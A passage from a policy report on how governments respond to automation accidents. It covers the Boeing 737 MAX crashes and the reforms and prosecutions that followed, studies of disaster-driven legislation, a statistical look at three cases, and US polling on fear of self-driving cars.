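Many people blamed the airline. Lion Air had a reputation for hiring inexperienced pilots and working them hard, although the captain had more than 5,100 hours on 737s and the first officer more than 4,200. The European Union had banned the airline from 2007 to 2016, and investigators rejected photographs that a mechanic had supplied as proof of the sensor repair. The crash was what Birkland would call a *potential* focusing event. It was sudden and deadly, but few people outside the industry thought the aircraft's design was at fault, because they could blame a second-rate airline and a faulty part.

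On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times. The pilots turned off the stabiliser's power, as the directive instructed, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board.

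Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of a first disaster failing to prevent a second. The regulator had the power to act and an estimate of the danger, and it issued a binding order within nine days of the first crash. But the order assumed that pilots could manage a failure that Boeing's own tests had shown to be very hard to manage.

### Delegated certification

Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA authorises certain employees of an aircraft manufacturer to inspect and approve parts of a new aircraft's design on the agency's behalf. The manufacturer pays these employees, but they are supposed to represent the FAA when they do this work.

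There are good reasons for the FAA to delegate certification work to Boeing employees. Boeing's engineers know their aircraft better than outside officials can, and the FAA would need far more staff to repeat their work. The authorised employees found the right problems, including the reliance on one sensor, but did not pass their concerns on to the FAA. The committee found that four authorised employees knew about the 10-second simulator test, and it found no evidence that any of them had reported it. In a 2016 Boeing survey of such staff, 39% of those who replied perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

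Congress was moving towards delegating more certification work to manufacturers when the MAX first crashed. The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018, which became law on 5 October, required the agency to delegate fully the functions listed in a manufacturer's approved manual, unless an investigation showed that safety required a limit. The Lion Air crash came 24 days later. The law did not affect the MAX's design, which the FAA had approved the year before. Congress amended the delegation provision in December 2020 and again in May 2024, according to the history in the U.S. Code.

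### The grounding

China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and the EU and Canada soon followed. The FAA said on 11 March that it lacked the evidence to act. After new data showed similarities between the two flights, it grounded the aircraft on 13 March, three days after the second crash and 135 days after the first.

Early predictions that a simple software update would quickly return the aircraft to service were far too optimistic. Investigators and engineers kept finding other problems, and the FAA did not lift its grounding order until 18 November 2020, 20 months after issuing it. Regulators elsewhere made their own decisions, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023.

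The revised MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once each time the angle becomes steep, and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls. The FAA also required simulator training, which Boeing had tried hard to avoid. According to the FAA's log of the case, its own inspectors, rather than Boeing's authorised staff, would examine every MAX built since the grounding before an airline could fly it.

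### The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act

The House passed an early version of the reform on 17 November 2020, a day before the FAA lifted its grounding order. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee that investigated the crashes, brought it up under a procedure normally used for bills with broad support (Congressional Record, *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act*, 2020). Congress then put a revised version into its year-end spending bill, which President Trump signed on 27 December 2020.

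Most of the main provisions answer a specific failure in the MAX programme.

| Failure | Provision in the 2020 act |
|---|---|
| Boeing played down MCAS and withheld test results | Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that changes an airliner's flight path without a pilot's command, and about failures that could be catastrophic |
| Boeing staff doing FAA work felt pressure from the company | The FAA must approve these staff individually, and interfering with them is punishable |
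| The FAA relied on Boeing's assumptions about pilots | The FAA must check such assumptions before delegating approval of critical design features |
| Boeing assumed that pilots would react within four seconds | Manufacturers must base reaction times on tests or other evidence |
| Boeing promised Southwest a discount linked to training | Manufacturers may not offer financial incentives over pilot training |
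| Several alarms confused the pilots | New airliners need a system that ranks warnings and helps pilots decide what to do first |
| Managers ignored or never heard safety concerns | Manufacturers need a formal safety management system, and their staff gain whistleblower protection |

AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"* stresses that the law kept delegation while tightening control over it. The act also ordered an independent review of Boeing's safety culture and authorised more than $75 million to strengthen the FAA's technical workforce. Although DeFazio's committee had called the existing system "fundamentally flawed", Congress chose to repair it and let manufacturers keep a role in certification. After 9/11, by contrast, Congress had taken airport screening away from private contractors.

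Some of the law's requirements depended on further work by the FAA. Under the U.S. Code, the rule on realistic reaction times applies only to aircraft approved after the agency issues the necessary regulations. The FAA did not finish its general rule on safety management systems until April 2024, and it gave manufacturers three more years to comply. Counting a law's provisions when it is signed can therefore overstate how much has changed.

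### What the crashes cost Boeing

Boeing dismissed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019. In January 2020 it estimated that the grounding would cost about $18.6 billion. This included $8.3 billion in compensation for airlines, $6.3 billion in higher production costs, and $4 billion for stopping the production line and restarting it slowly. The grounding lasted another ten months, so the final cost was higher, though the later losses are hard to separate from those caused by the pandemic.

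Most of this counts as a cost of regulation under the response yardstick, because a government order kept the aircraft out of service. Some of it does not, because airlines and passengers would probably have avoided the MAX for a while even if no regulator had acted.

In January 2021 the Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving FAA officials about MCAS. The department agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company improved its compliance. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, of which only $243.6 million was a criminal fine. Another $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines, and $500 million was for the victims' families. Prosecutors charged only one individual, Boeing's former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

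### The alerting deadline that Congress relaxed

The 2020 act gave manufacturers two years before the requirement for modern alerting systems took effect. Every Boeing airliner except the 737 already had such a system. During the MAX's development, the FAA had accepted Boeing's argument that adding one would be impractical and too expensive.

By late 2022 Boeing still needed approval for the smallest and largest versions of the aircraft, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, and could not meet the 27 December deadline. Without a waiver, it would have had to fully redesign their alerting systems, according to The Columbian. Boeing had more than 1,000 orders for the two versions. Some aviation unions warned that keeping the deadline could lead to job losses, Claims Journal (2022) reported, while DeFazio, the retired pilot Chesley "Sully" Sullenberger and families of crash victims opposed a waiver.

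Congress exempted any aircraft whose manufacturer had applied for approval before 27 December 2020. In return, it required Boeing to pay for two improvements to every MAX, including those already in service. The first is a "synthetic" angle-of-attack reading, which a computer calculates from other data and compares with readings from the two physical sensors. The second lets pilots silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

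This was a rollback for the MAX 7 and MAX 10, but existing aircraft became safer. Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. lawmakers back key Boeing 737 MAX deadline waiver* cites officials who expected the additional reading to help prevent MCAS from activating wrongly. It is less clear how much credit Congress deserves, because many people already considered the upgrades a "foregone conclusion", according to Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX*. Boeing may therefore have given up little to get the exemption.

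The episode also shows how an industry can weaken a rule without attacking its purpose. Supporters of a waiver cited jobs, orders and the benefit of keeping cockpits similar across the fleet so that pilots could move easily between versions, but nobody argued that confusing alarms were acceptable. The supporters' concerns all became more pressing as the deadline approached.

### The door plug and the end of the prosecution

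On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The NTSB found that Boeing's workers had removed four bolts during a factory repair and not put them back. The accident revived the political pressure from the earlier crashes, although no automated system was involved.

The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day and later limited MAX production to 38 a month, a limit it raised to 42 in October 2025. Its other penalties were small for a company of Boeing's size. Fortune (2025) reported that the agency sought $3.1 million in fines for a series of alleged violations, including the Alaska Airlines case.

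The independent review that Congress ordered in 2020 was published in February 2024 and found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and its other employees over safety. Congress amended the rules on delegation again in the FAA law that followed in May. The section of the U.S. Code on the FAA's supervision of manufacturers' authorised staff now provides $3 million a year through 2028.

The panel blew out two days before Boeing's agreement with prosecutors was due to end. In May 2024 the Department of Justice decided that the company had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate compliance programme. Boeing agreed in July to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal that December, partly because of how the government would choose an outside monitor.

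In May 2025, under a new administration, prosecutors agreed to drop the case if Boeing paid or invested about $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million more for the families and $455 million for its own safety and compliance work. The judge dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, leaving Boeing without a criminal conviction for the crashes. He doubted that the agreement served the public interest, but concluded that he had no authority to make the government continue the prosecution.

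### The return of delegated powers

Boeing had kept most of its delegated work throughout, but it lost the power to issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm at the end of production that each aircraft is safe to operate. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) attributes this loss to the door-plug accident. But FAA (2026) dates it to 2019 for the MAX, after the two crashes, and to 2022 for the 787, because of production problems.

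The suspension did not address the main failure behind the crashes. MCAS was approved as part of the aircraft's design, while an airworthiness certificate concerns whether a particular aircraft matches an approved design. A perfect factory inspection of the Lion Air jet would have found that Boeing had built MCAS as intended. Such inspections were directly relevant after the door-plug accident, however.

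In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegation programme for three years. From 29 September, Boeing and the agency issued certificates for some aircraft in alternating weeks, as FAA (2025) had announced. This let the FAA make a rough check of whether Boeing's staff found similar problems to those its own inspectors found. After eight months it judged the results comparable, and on 20 July 2026 it again allowed Boeing to issue the certificates for all MAX and 787 aircraft. Walsh (2026), in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, reports that the agency will keep inspecting and auditing Boeing's production lines.

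The results from the alternating weeks are better evidence than a promise from Boeing would have been. But both groups knew that the FAA was comparing them, and they may not work as carefully after the trial ends.

The slow approval of the remaining versions suggests that certification has become more demanding. The MAX 7 first flew in March 2018, but the FAA did not approve it until 3 August 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributes the delay to technical problems and closer scrutiny by regulators. According to FAA (2026), the agency carried out or directly reviewed much of the work on flight controls, pilot behaviour and alerts. It also required a redesign of the system that keeps ice off the engines.

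The FAA then certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, when 1,555 orders were waiting. The 2022 exemption had released the aircraft from the 2020 act's requirement for a modern alerting system, so *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) goes too far in calling it the first commercial aircraft certified under the act's "full requirements".

### Blame for the company more than the software

Both crashes were automation accidents in the sense used here. The MCAS software moved the stabiliser when no pilot had commanded it, and neither aircraft would have dived as it did without MCAS. Yet the official response dealt mainly with Boeing's conduct and the FAA's weakness.

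The House committee organised its findings around production pressure, faulty design assumptions, concealment, conflicts of interest and Boeing's influence over the FAA. Of these, only the design assumptions were mainly about how the aircraft worked. The criminal charge was about deceiving officials. Even the pilots' representatives criticised Boeing. Dan Carey, then president of the union for American Airlines pilots, rejected the suggestion that American crews would have coped better, and Sullenberger said designers should not leave "inadvertent traps" for pilots.

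Blaming Boeing rather than the software was mostly fair. MCAS followed a simple rule exactly as Boeing had programmed it, and people had chosen to rely on a single sensor, increase the system's power and leave it out of the manual. Comparing the reading with that of the second sensor could have prevented both crashes. Blaming the company did not make regulators lenient, as the 20-month grounding shows.

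Automation itself received some attention. The Congressional Research Service report *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* notes that investigations raised questions about the growing use of automated flight controls and how crews interact with them. It also says the 2020 act directed the FAA to work with other countries on the effects of new automation. The act's section list includes a research centre for automated systems and human factors in aircraft (U.S. Congress, 2020).

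The disclosure requirement may matter most because it covers any system that changes an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, whether it is as simple as MCAS or far more complicated. It is a general rule about automation, but it applies only to large aircraft. The crashes created no new duties for carmakers or trading firms whose software was just as poorly documented.

No one with much influence tried to reduce the amount of automation in airliners. The 737 MAX still has a revised version of MCAS, and one of the required improvements adds another computer calculation to check the sensors. People in aviation usually responded to unreliable automation by improving it and giving pilots more training in taking over from it.

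### Scoring the response

| Measure | Result for the 737 MAX |
|---|---|
| Speed | 9 days from the first crash to a directive, but 135 to a US grounding; 3 days from the second crash to the grounding and 658 to a statute |
| Legal force | Emergency order, then a federal statute |
| Breadth | Makers of large aircraft, with some provisions for Boeing's MAX alone |
| Cost to industry | More than $18 billion for Boeing, mostly from the grounding; much less for other manufacturers |
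| Survival | After five years, the statute in force but its alerting rule relaxed for the MAX; in late 2026, delegated powers restored, the prosecution over and safety upgrades still due |

The response to the 737 MAX crashes counts as sweeping regulation because a binding law covers a whole class of aircraft. It was also much more expensive than anything that followed the Tempe death. But it was narrower than the response to 9/11 and took longer to become law. Congress passed all three major laws described earlier within 440 days of the 9/11 attacks.

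Speed of response is a misleading measure for the first crash. A binding order within nine days would normally be an excellent result, but this one left the dangerous software in place. Policy changed only after a second crash with the same cause, because people could then no longer blame the problem on one airline. This case is a reason for caution about forecasts that a single accident will change policy, since it took two crashes and 346 deaths in an industry whose regulator could already ground an aircraft overnight.

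Under Congress's remaining safety deadlines, from October 2027 the FAA may not certify a newly built MAX for flight unless its design includes the synthetic sensor reading and the means to silence false warnings. From October 2029, nobody may operate an older MAX without them. FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) commits the agency to monitoring whether Boeing and US airlines are on schedule. If they fall behind, Congress will face the same kind of choice it faced in 2022, but with many more aircraft in passenger service.

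## Studies of many disasters: how often the law changes and for how long

The flash crash, the Tempe death and the 737 MAX crashes brought very different responses, and three cases are too few to show which is typical. Researchers have studied many other disasters, most of them unrelated to computers. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, call it a "commonplace assertion" among scholars that new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) quote that article in *Recalibrating risk*, but say the belief is so widespread that it has gone "virtually unexamined".

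### How a disaster turns into a law

Kingdon's policy windows are hard to use because public attention can shift to a new problem overnight, while a workable proposal usually takes years. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains that specialists have to revise a proposal until it is technically feasible, affordable and acceptable to politicians. Advocates therefore keep their favourite solutions ready and wait for a problem to attach them to, but most windows close before anyone can use them. Politicians may also lose interest in a problem if they don't know of a solution. That would help explain why Herzberg's death faded from federal politics, since there was no accepted safety test.

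An issue can reach the agenda without producing a law. Brookings describes a later version of the model, by Herweg and colleagues, with two windows. In the first, a problem and a solution are joined in a proposal. In the second, the proposal's supporters need enough votes to pass it, and a rival party or a committee with a veto can still block it.

The economist Anthony Downs placed more emphasis on the public's loss of interest. In his "issue-attention cycle" of 1972, a problem exists for some time before people notice it. They become alarmed and eager to solve it, then realise how much a solution would cost. Interest declines, and in the final stage the problem gets only occasional attention. On this account, a reform can lose support even if no one lobbies against it.

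In a 1997 book and a 1998 article, Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to see who was in a position to use them, partly by studying what witnesses told congressional committees. An organised community of scientists and engineers used each earthquake to argue for safer building. Hurricanes had no equivalent group at the time, so the discussion was mostly about relief. After oil spills and nuclear accidents, environmental groups and industry fought over what the event meant. According to Brookings' summary of the result, whether a focusing event opens a window for policy change depends on existing public interest, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to act.

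Birkland later added aviation security to his comparisons, a field where bombings and hijackings have repeatedly led to new laws. The comparisons explain well why similar amounts of damage lead to different politics, but they cover only a few fields and do not give a probability that the next disaster will change the law.

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes the theory closest to the forecast of a 9/11-sized reaction. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can think of an example. After a vivid event, some people express alarm, and others who know little about the subject reasonably take that alarm as information. Others join in because they don't want to seem callous. Each new expression of concern makes the danger easier to call to mind, which leads more people to express concern. Activists, companies and officials can start or speed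 up such a cascade by directing attention to the cases that suit them.

The response can then be out of proportion to the risk, or even address the wrong cause. Kuran and Sunstein include the explosion of TWA Flight 800 off New York in July 1996, which killed 230 people, among their examples of costly errors. Many people suspected a bomb, and 84 days after the explosion President Bill Clinton signed a law with new aviation security measures. Investigators eventually concluded that fuel vapour in a tank had ignited.

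Kuran and Sunstein think some cascades help by drawing attention to neglected problems, but their main examples are scares they consider exaggerated. These examples show that a modest danger can provoke a very large reaction, but not that this is common.

### How often new laws follow

Measuring how often disasters change the law would require a list of all serious disasters, including those that politicians ignored and most people have forgotten. *Policy Shock*, a 2017 book and the best-known collection of studies, does not attempt this. It examines oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in the United States, Europe and Japan. The responses it covers range from cosmetic measures that hide inaction to tighter standards and reorganised government agencies.

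In the book's closing chapter, Balleisen and colleagues say they studied cases in which some regulatory change typically did follow a crisis. They wanted to learn how rules change after a crisis, not whether they do. The share of their cases that led to new rules therefore can't be used to estimate how often crises change the law.

They also name exceptions in both directions. US mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy perhaps produced no significant regulatory change, while the Acid Rain Program of 1990 was created without a preceding crisis. Whether Katrina is an exception depends on the definition used, because Congress reorganised the federal disaster agency the year after the storm. That changed the law, but it is not sweeping regulation in the sense used here.

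Mass shootings happen often enough to study statistically. *The impact of mass shootings on gun policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) compared US states over 25 years. A mass shooting led legislators in that state to introduce 15% more gun bills in the following year. Per death, mass shootings had about 66 times the effect of ordinary gun homicides on the number of bills, which is strong evidence that sudden, visible events attract disproportionate attention.

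However, Luca and his co-authors found no significant increase in enacted laws that tightened gun restrictions. In states with Republican-controlled legislatures, the annual number of laws that loosened restrictions roughly doubled. A disaster can therefore produce a burst of legislation in the opposite direction from the one a forecaster expected, as happened on a smaller scale with Arizona's largely permissive law on self-driving cars.

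The timing of a disaster also affects how governments respond. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) examined about 5,000 natural disasters worldwide between 1968 and 2002. The United States was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with the Olympic Games or other big news. The Olympics do not affect how much help the victims need, so the difference is good evidence that news coverage itself influences governments. However, passing a law is much harder than granting relief and requires attention for far longer.

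Brookings cites a 2024 study by Schiff, who found that public discussion on social media about AI's economic effects influenced the agenda in Congress, but discussion about AI's ethics did not.

There are many studies of policy windows, but their findings are hard to combine. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a count of 311 studies that applied Kingdon's model between 2000 and 2014, covering at least 65 countries. They worry that the model's flexibility lets researchers use it as a metaphor without measuring its parts. If a law passes, a researcher can always say afterwards that a window was open.

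### Four disasters that led to lasting laws

Large, durable laws sometimes follow accidents. The four accidents below are useful for comparison because each led to a binding federal statute that is still in force.

| Disaster | Harm | Time to statute | Main new requirement | Proposed before the disaster? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | 105 deaths | About 8 months | Evidence of safety before a new drug goes on sale | A broader drug bill, from 1933 |
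| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | About 11 million gallons of oil spilled | 512 days | Double hulls and greater liability for spills | Liability bills, from the 1970s |
| Northeast blackout, 2003 | About 50 million people without power | 725 days | Mandatory reliability standards for the grid | Yes, from the late 1990s |
| Colgan Air crash, 2009 | 50 deaths | 535 days | More experience for co-pilots and new rest rules | Only in part |

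In 1937, a Tennessee company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent. According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, 71 adults and 34 children died. No law required the company to test the product for safety or get the government's approval. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the stock only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that the product contained alcohol.

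Reformers had been trying for years to replace the weak 1906 drug law. FDA's *Part II* describes their demands for food standards, factory inspections and a ban on false medical claims, which journalists and consumer organisations helped push for. Carpenter and Sin's sources include congressional hearings on the subject from 1933, 1934 and 1935. *Food and drug legislation in the New Deal* describes a five-year struggle between interest groups before the new act passed in June 1938.

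The deaths helped to end this struggle and also changed the bill. Congress added a requirement that companies show a new drug to be safe before selling it, which went well beyond the old complaints about false claims. According to ACSH, an advocacy group, mothers of children who had died wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt, and women's organisations campaigned for the strongest possible law. A new drug could still go on sale automatically if the FDA did not object in time, so ACSH overstates the agency's resulting control over new drugs when it calls it "virtually unrestricted". Congress ended automatic approval in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects abroad.

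The Exxon Valdez spill ended an even longer deadlock. Congress had considered oil spill liability bills since the 1970s, but members could not agree whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. After the spill, they let the states keep their own rules. The House passed the final bill 360 to 0 and the Senate 99 to 0. The law gave tanker owners 25 years, until 2015, to finish replacing or retiring single-hull ships.

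The 2003 blackout is the closest of the four to an automation accident. Alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, stopped working on the afternoon of 14 August. For more than an hour, the operators did not realise that the software had failed or that their power lines were in trouble. Overloaded lines sagged into trees and shut down. Automatic protection systems then disconnected other lines and power plants in eight US states and Ontario.

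Investigators also blamed FirstEnergy for failing to trim trees and for not understanding the weaknesses of its own network, so it is debatable, as it was in Tempe, whether software was "a main cause". The top recommendation of a joint US-Canadian task force was to make reliability standards mandatory. The standards had been voluntary, and bills to make them mandatory had been before Congress for several years.

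Even so, the law took almost two years. The reliability rules were part of a huge energy bill that the Senate blocked in November 2003, largely because of a dispute over legal protection for the makers of a petrol additive. President George W. Bush signed a new version in August 2005, and the first mandatory standards became enforceable in June 2007. Companies that broke them could be fined up to $1 million a day. The standards apply only to the power grid, so the software failure did not lead to a general law about software.

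In the Colgan Air crash, the captain of a small airliner approaching Buffalo, New York, responded wrongly to a stall warning. Relatives of the dead lobbied persistently for better pilot training and rest. Congress raised the minimum experience for an airline co-pilot to 1,500 flying hours, with exceptions for some military and university training. But both pilots in the crash already had more than 2,000 hours, so this rule would not have disqualified either of them. Congress was responding to a broader complaint about inexperienced crews at regional airlines. It kept the rule in 2024, although airlines had wanted to let pilots do more of the training in simulators.

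### What the four cases had in common

In all four cases a federal regulator already existed, so Congress did not need to create one first. People could also state each cause in a sentence: a poisonous solvent, a tanker on a reef, a power company that did not know the state of its lines, a crew that mishandled a stall. In each case an organised group wanted a new law, whether it was a consumer or environmental organisation, a task force of engineers or the families of the dead.

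Proposals were often ready before the disaster, but this mattered less than the policy-window theory suggests. The reliability standards were ready before the blackout but took longer to become law than any of the others. Congress wrote much of its response to the Colgan Air crash afterwards and finished more than six months faster. It broadly did the same after the 737 MAX crashes, when bereaved families and a powerful committee made up for the lack of a finished bill. The 658 days from the second crash to the statute were ordinary compared with these four cases.

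These features do not guarantee a law. After a mass shooting in the United States, there are nearly always bills ready, organised campaigners, a known culprit and a federal agency that regulates guns, but there are also well-organised opponents. The oil and drug companies had opposed earlier reforms too, but after a disaster few legislators wanted to defend single-hulled tankers or untested medicines. A better list of conditions would include weak or divided opposition.

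When Elaine Herzberg was killed in the Tempe crash, a regulator already existed, and by November 2019 the NTSB had simple recommendations. But no large group campaigned in her name for a particular federal rule, people could blame the operator, and the industry had supporters in both parties. Birkland's work would lead one to expect no law under these conditions, although this kind of argument is easy to make once the outcome is known.

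### How long the rules last

The fullest account of rollback comes from financial regulation. Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, calls the pattern the "Regulatory Sine Curve". Banks usually have the advantage over investors because they are few, rich and always concerned with the rules, while investors are numerous, scattered and poorly organised. A crisis gives an ambitious politician a reason to organise the public for a short time, and a law passes. Attention then fades and the banks regain their advantage. Officials implement the law half-heartedly, enforcement weakens, and eventually Congress trims the law itself.

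Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, applied this to the years after the 2008 financial crisis. Congress had told regulators to restrict bonuses that encourage excessive risk-taking, but they never adopted the rule. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold for the strictest bank supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Coffee thought the first figure was probably too low and the second might be too high. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank failed with about $200 billion in assets, which put it between the old threshold and the new one.

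This pattern is little help in predicting dates, because the cycle can take anything from a few years to a century. In Coffee's examples, Britain's restrictions on new companies after the crash of 1720 lasted about a century, and the American banking and securities laws of the 1930s stayed largely intact for half a century. The retreat from the 2010 reforms began after only a few years.

Coffee explains the differences by how well voters understood the laws. The public could easily identify villains in the crash of 1929, and the new laws were visibly aimed at them. Few voters in 2018 could have said what a bank's leverage ratio was, or noticed when it changed. By this reasoning, a rule that passengers can understand, such as the one on co-pilot experience, should outlast technical rules like the alerting requirement that Congress relaxed for the 737 MAX. Coffee also finds that European rules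 come more slowly but last longer, because no single party can win control of the whole EU and reverse them.

Some rollback is also sensible. Coffee accepts that rushed laws can go too far, citing a 2002 audit requirement that proved too expensive for small companies. Other scholars argue that laws passed after a market crash are nearly always bad. If they are right, the survival measure in the response yardstick shows how long a law lasted but not how good it was.

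Government bodies seem to last longer than rules. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested Downs's idea against 2,071 cases in which the US government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between 1933 and 1982. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade. Environmental changes were the most concentrated, with 67% in the 1970s and early 1980s. But activity did not fall back to its old level after the peak. In five areas, including defence, welfare and transport, it averaged 66% more than before the peak.

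That figure can mislead because the periods before and after a peak differ in length. Transport had 59 changes in the nearly 27 years before its peak decade, the 1960s, and 22 in the 12½ years after it, so its rate fell slightly, from 2.2 a year to 1.8. Welfare's rate roughly doubled. The study also counts every kind of reorganisation, whether or not a disaster caused it.

The general finding is still plausible. Once an agency has a budget, its staff and the people who depend on it resist its abolition. The TSA fits this pattern, as do the mandatory grid standards, which a permanent body writes and enforces. To judge whether a response will last, a forecaster can check whether it creates an institution or only a duty that companies would like to escape.

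### The arithmetic of three cases

None of the three automation accidents brought a response on the scale of 9/11. It is tempting to conclude that such responses are very unlikely, but three cases are too few to show it. Suppose that every accident independently has the same probability *p* of causing a response that large. The probability that three in a row fail to do so is (1 − *p*)³. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability drops to 5%:

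*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63.

So the record is compatible with a rate of 9/11-scale responses as high as 63%. If the true rate were 50%, there would still be a one in eight chance that none of three accidents led to such a response. If it were 7.5%, that chance would be 79%. Lowering the upper bound to below 10% would take 29 cases in a row without a 9/11-scale response.

Adding the four comparison disasters would make seven cases and lower the bound to about 35%. But they are poor additions because they are known for the strong laws that followed, and only the blackout involved a software failure.

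The lower standard for sweeping regulation leaves the rate just as uncertain. By that standard, the flash crash and the 737 MAX crashes led to sweeping regulation and the Tempe crash did not. Two out of three gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 99% for the underlying rate.

The three cases are also not fully independent. They all happened in or mainly concerned one country within nine years, and the same Congress, courts and business lobbies shaped much of what followed. If their outcomes had a correlation of 0.5, a standard rough correction would count them as only 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 independent cases, which would raise the upper bound to about 86%.

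Selection is harder to correct for. These accidents are famous, and probably got more political attention than obscure ones, so the rate for all automation accidents may well be lower. But the three together killed 347 people, while the 9/11 attacks killed nearly 3,000. If only a disaster as deadly as 9/11 can produce as large a reaction, none of the three had a real chance of producing one, and we can learn almost nothing from them about how governments would respond to a machine that killed thousands.

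## Surveys and experiments on how people react when machines cause harm

Researchers use surveys and experiments to test two assumptions behind the forecasts: that the public would blame the machine for an accident, and that people would stay alarmed long enough for politicians to act.

### Fear of self-driving cars before and after the Tempe crash

The most useful polls come from AAA, the American motoring association, which has surveyed attitudes to fully self-driving vehicles since 2016. By chance, it ran one poll three months before Elaine Herzberg's death and another a few weeks after.

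Fear of self-driving cars seemed to be fading before the crash. In January 2018, *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don't Trust Self-Driving Cars* (Korosec, 2018) reported on an AAA survey of 1,004 adults, interviewed by landline and mobile phone. AAA found that 63% of US drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving car, but 20 million more drivers would trust one than a year earlier. In April, 73% were afraid, 20% would trust the car and 7% were unsure, according to AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018). The share who were afraid rose most among millennials, from 49% to 64%.

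AAA gave a margin of error of 4 points for a similar poll in 2019. If the two earlier polls had the same margin, the margin on the difference between them would be

√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points,

so the 10-point rise was very probably real. It is harder to say how much of it was due to Herzberg's death. A driver using Tesla's Autopilot died in California five days after her, and AAA attributed the change to "high profile incidents" in general.

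Korosec (2018), in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*, gives AAA's figure for early 2017 as 78%, so drivers were slightly less afraid just after the crash than a year before it.

| AAA poll | Drivers afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018 | 73% |
| January 2019 | 71% |
| January 2020 (new method) | About 60% |
| Early 2021 | 54% |
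| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| January 2025 | About 60% |

Opinion did not recover quickly. AAA's *Three in Four Americans Remain Afraid of Fully Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019) reports a telephone poll of 1,008 adults ten months after the crash. The share who were afraid had fallen from 73% to 71%, a change well within the margin of error. On this evidence, the forecasters were right to expect alarm to last at least some months. In a fact sheet on the same poll, AAA (2019) quoted its engineering director, Greg Brannon, who thought the cause might be close attention to incidents or simply fear of the unknown.

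These polls are not enough to determine whether or when opinion returned to its level before the crash. In 2020 AAA switched to a panel whose members mostly answered online, and its *Consumer Sentiment on Automated Vehicles* (2020) warns against direct comparison with earlier years. That year 12% said they would trust the car and 28% were unsure, which leaves about 60% afraid. Only 7% had been unsure in April 2018, so much of the apparent drop in fear probably came from people who would have told an interviewer they were afraid but chose "unsure" online. AAA's *Most Americans Not Ready for Self-Driving Cars* (2021) reports that an even larger share, 32%, were unsure.

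The later polls suggest that fear can rise sharply without a famous accident. Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* reports that fear rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, a larger increase than the one after Tempe. AAA ran the 2023 poll early that year, months before the Cruise crash in San Francisco. In early 2024, after that crash, fear was no higher. California had suspended Cruise's permits even though national opinion barely moved. After Herzberg's death, fear rose but Congress passed nothing. Two accidents are too few to establish a rule, but they don't support the idea that national alarm determines how regulators respond.

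Other polls from 2018 are less helpful because they lack a baseline from the year before the crash. Brookings found that 21% of adult internet users were inclined to ride in a self-driving car and 61% were not, but it had no earlier poll with the same wording. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity that AAA set up, found only marginal changes in attitudes between 2018 and 2020 in its annual online survey, described in *Public Understanding and Perception of Automated Vehicles, United States, 2018* (2022), but the survey's questions on automated vehicles date only from 2018.

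### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, six in ten US drivers told AAA they were afraid to ride in a self-driving car, and 13% said they would trust one, up from 9% a year earlier (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*). The survey sampled 888 drivers and had a margin of error of 4.4 points, so the rise in trust may be noise.

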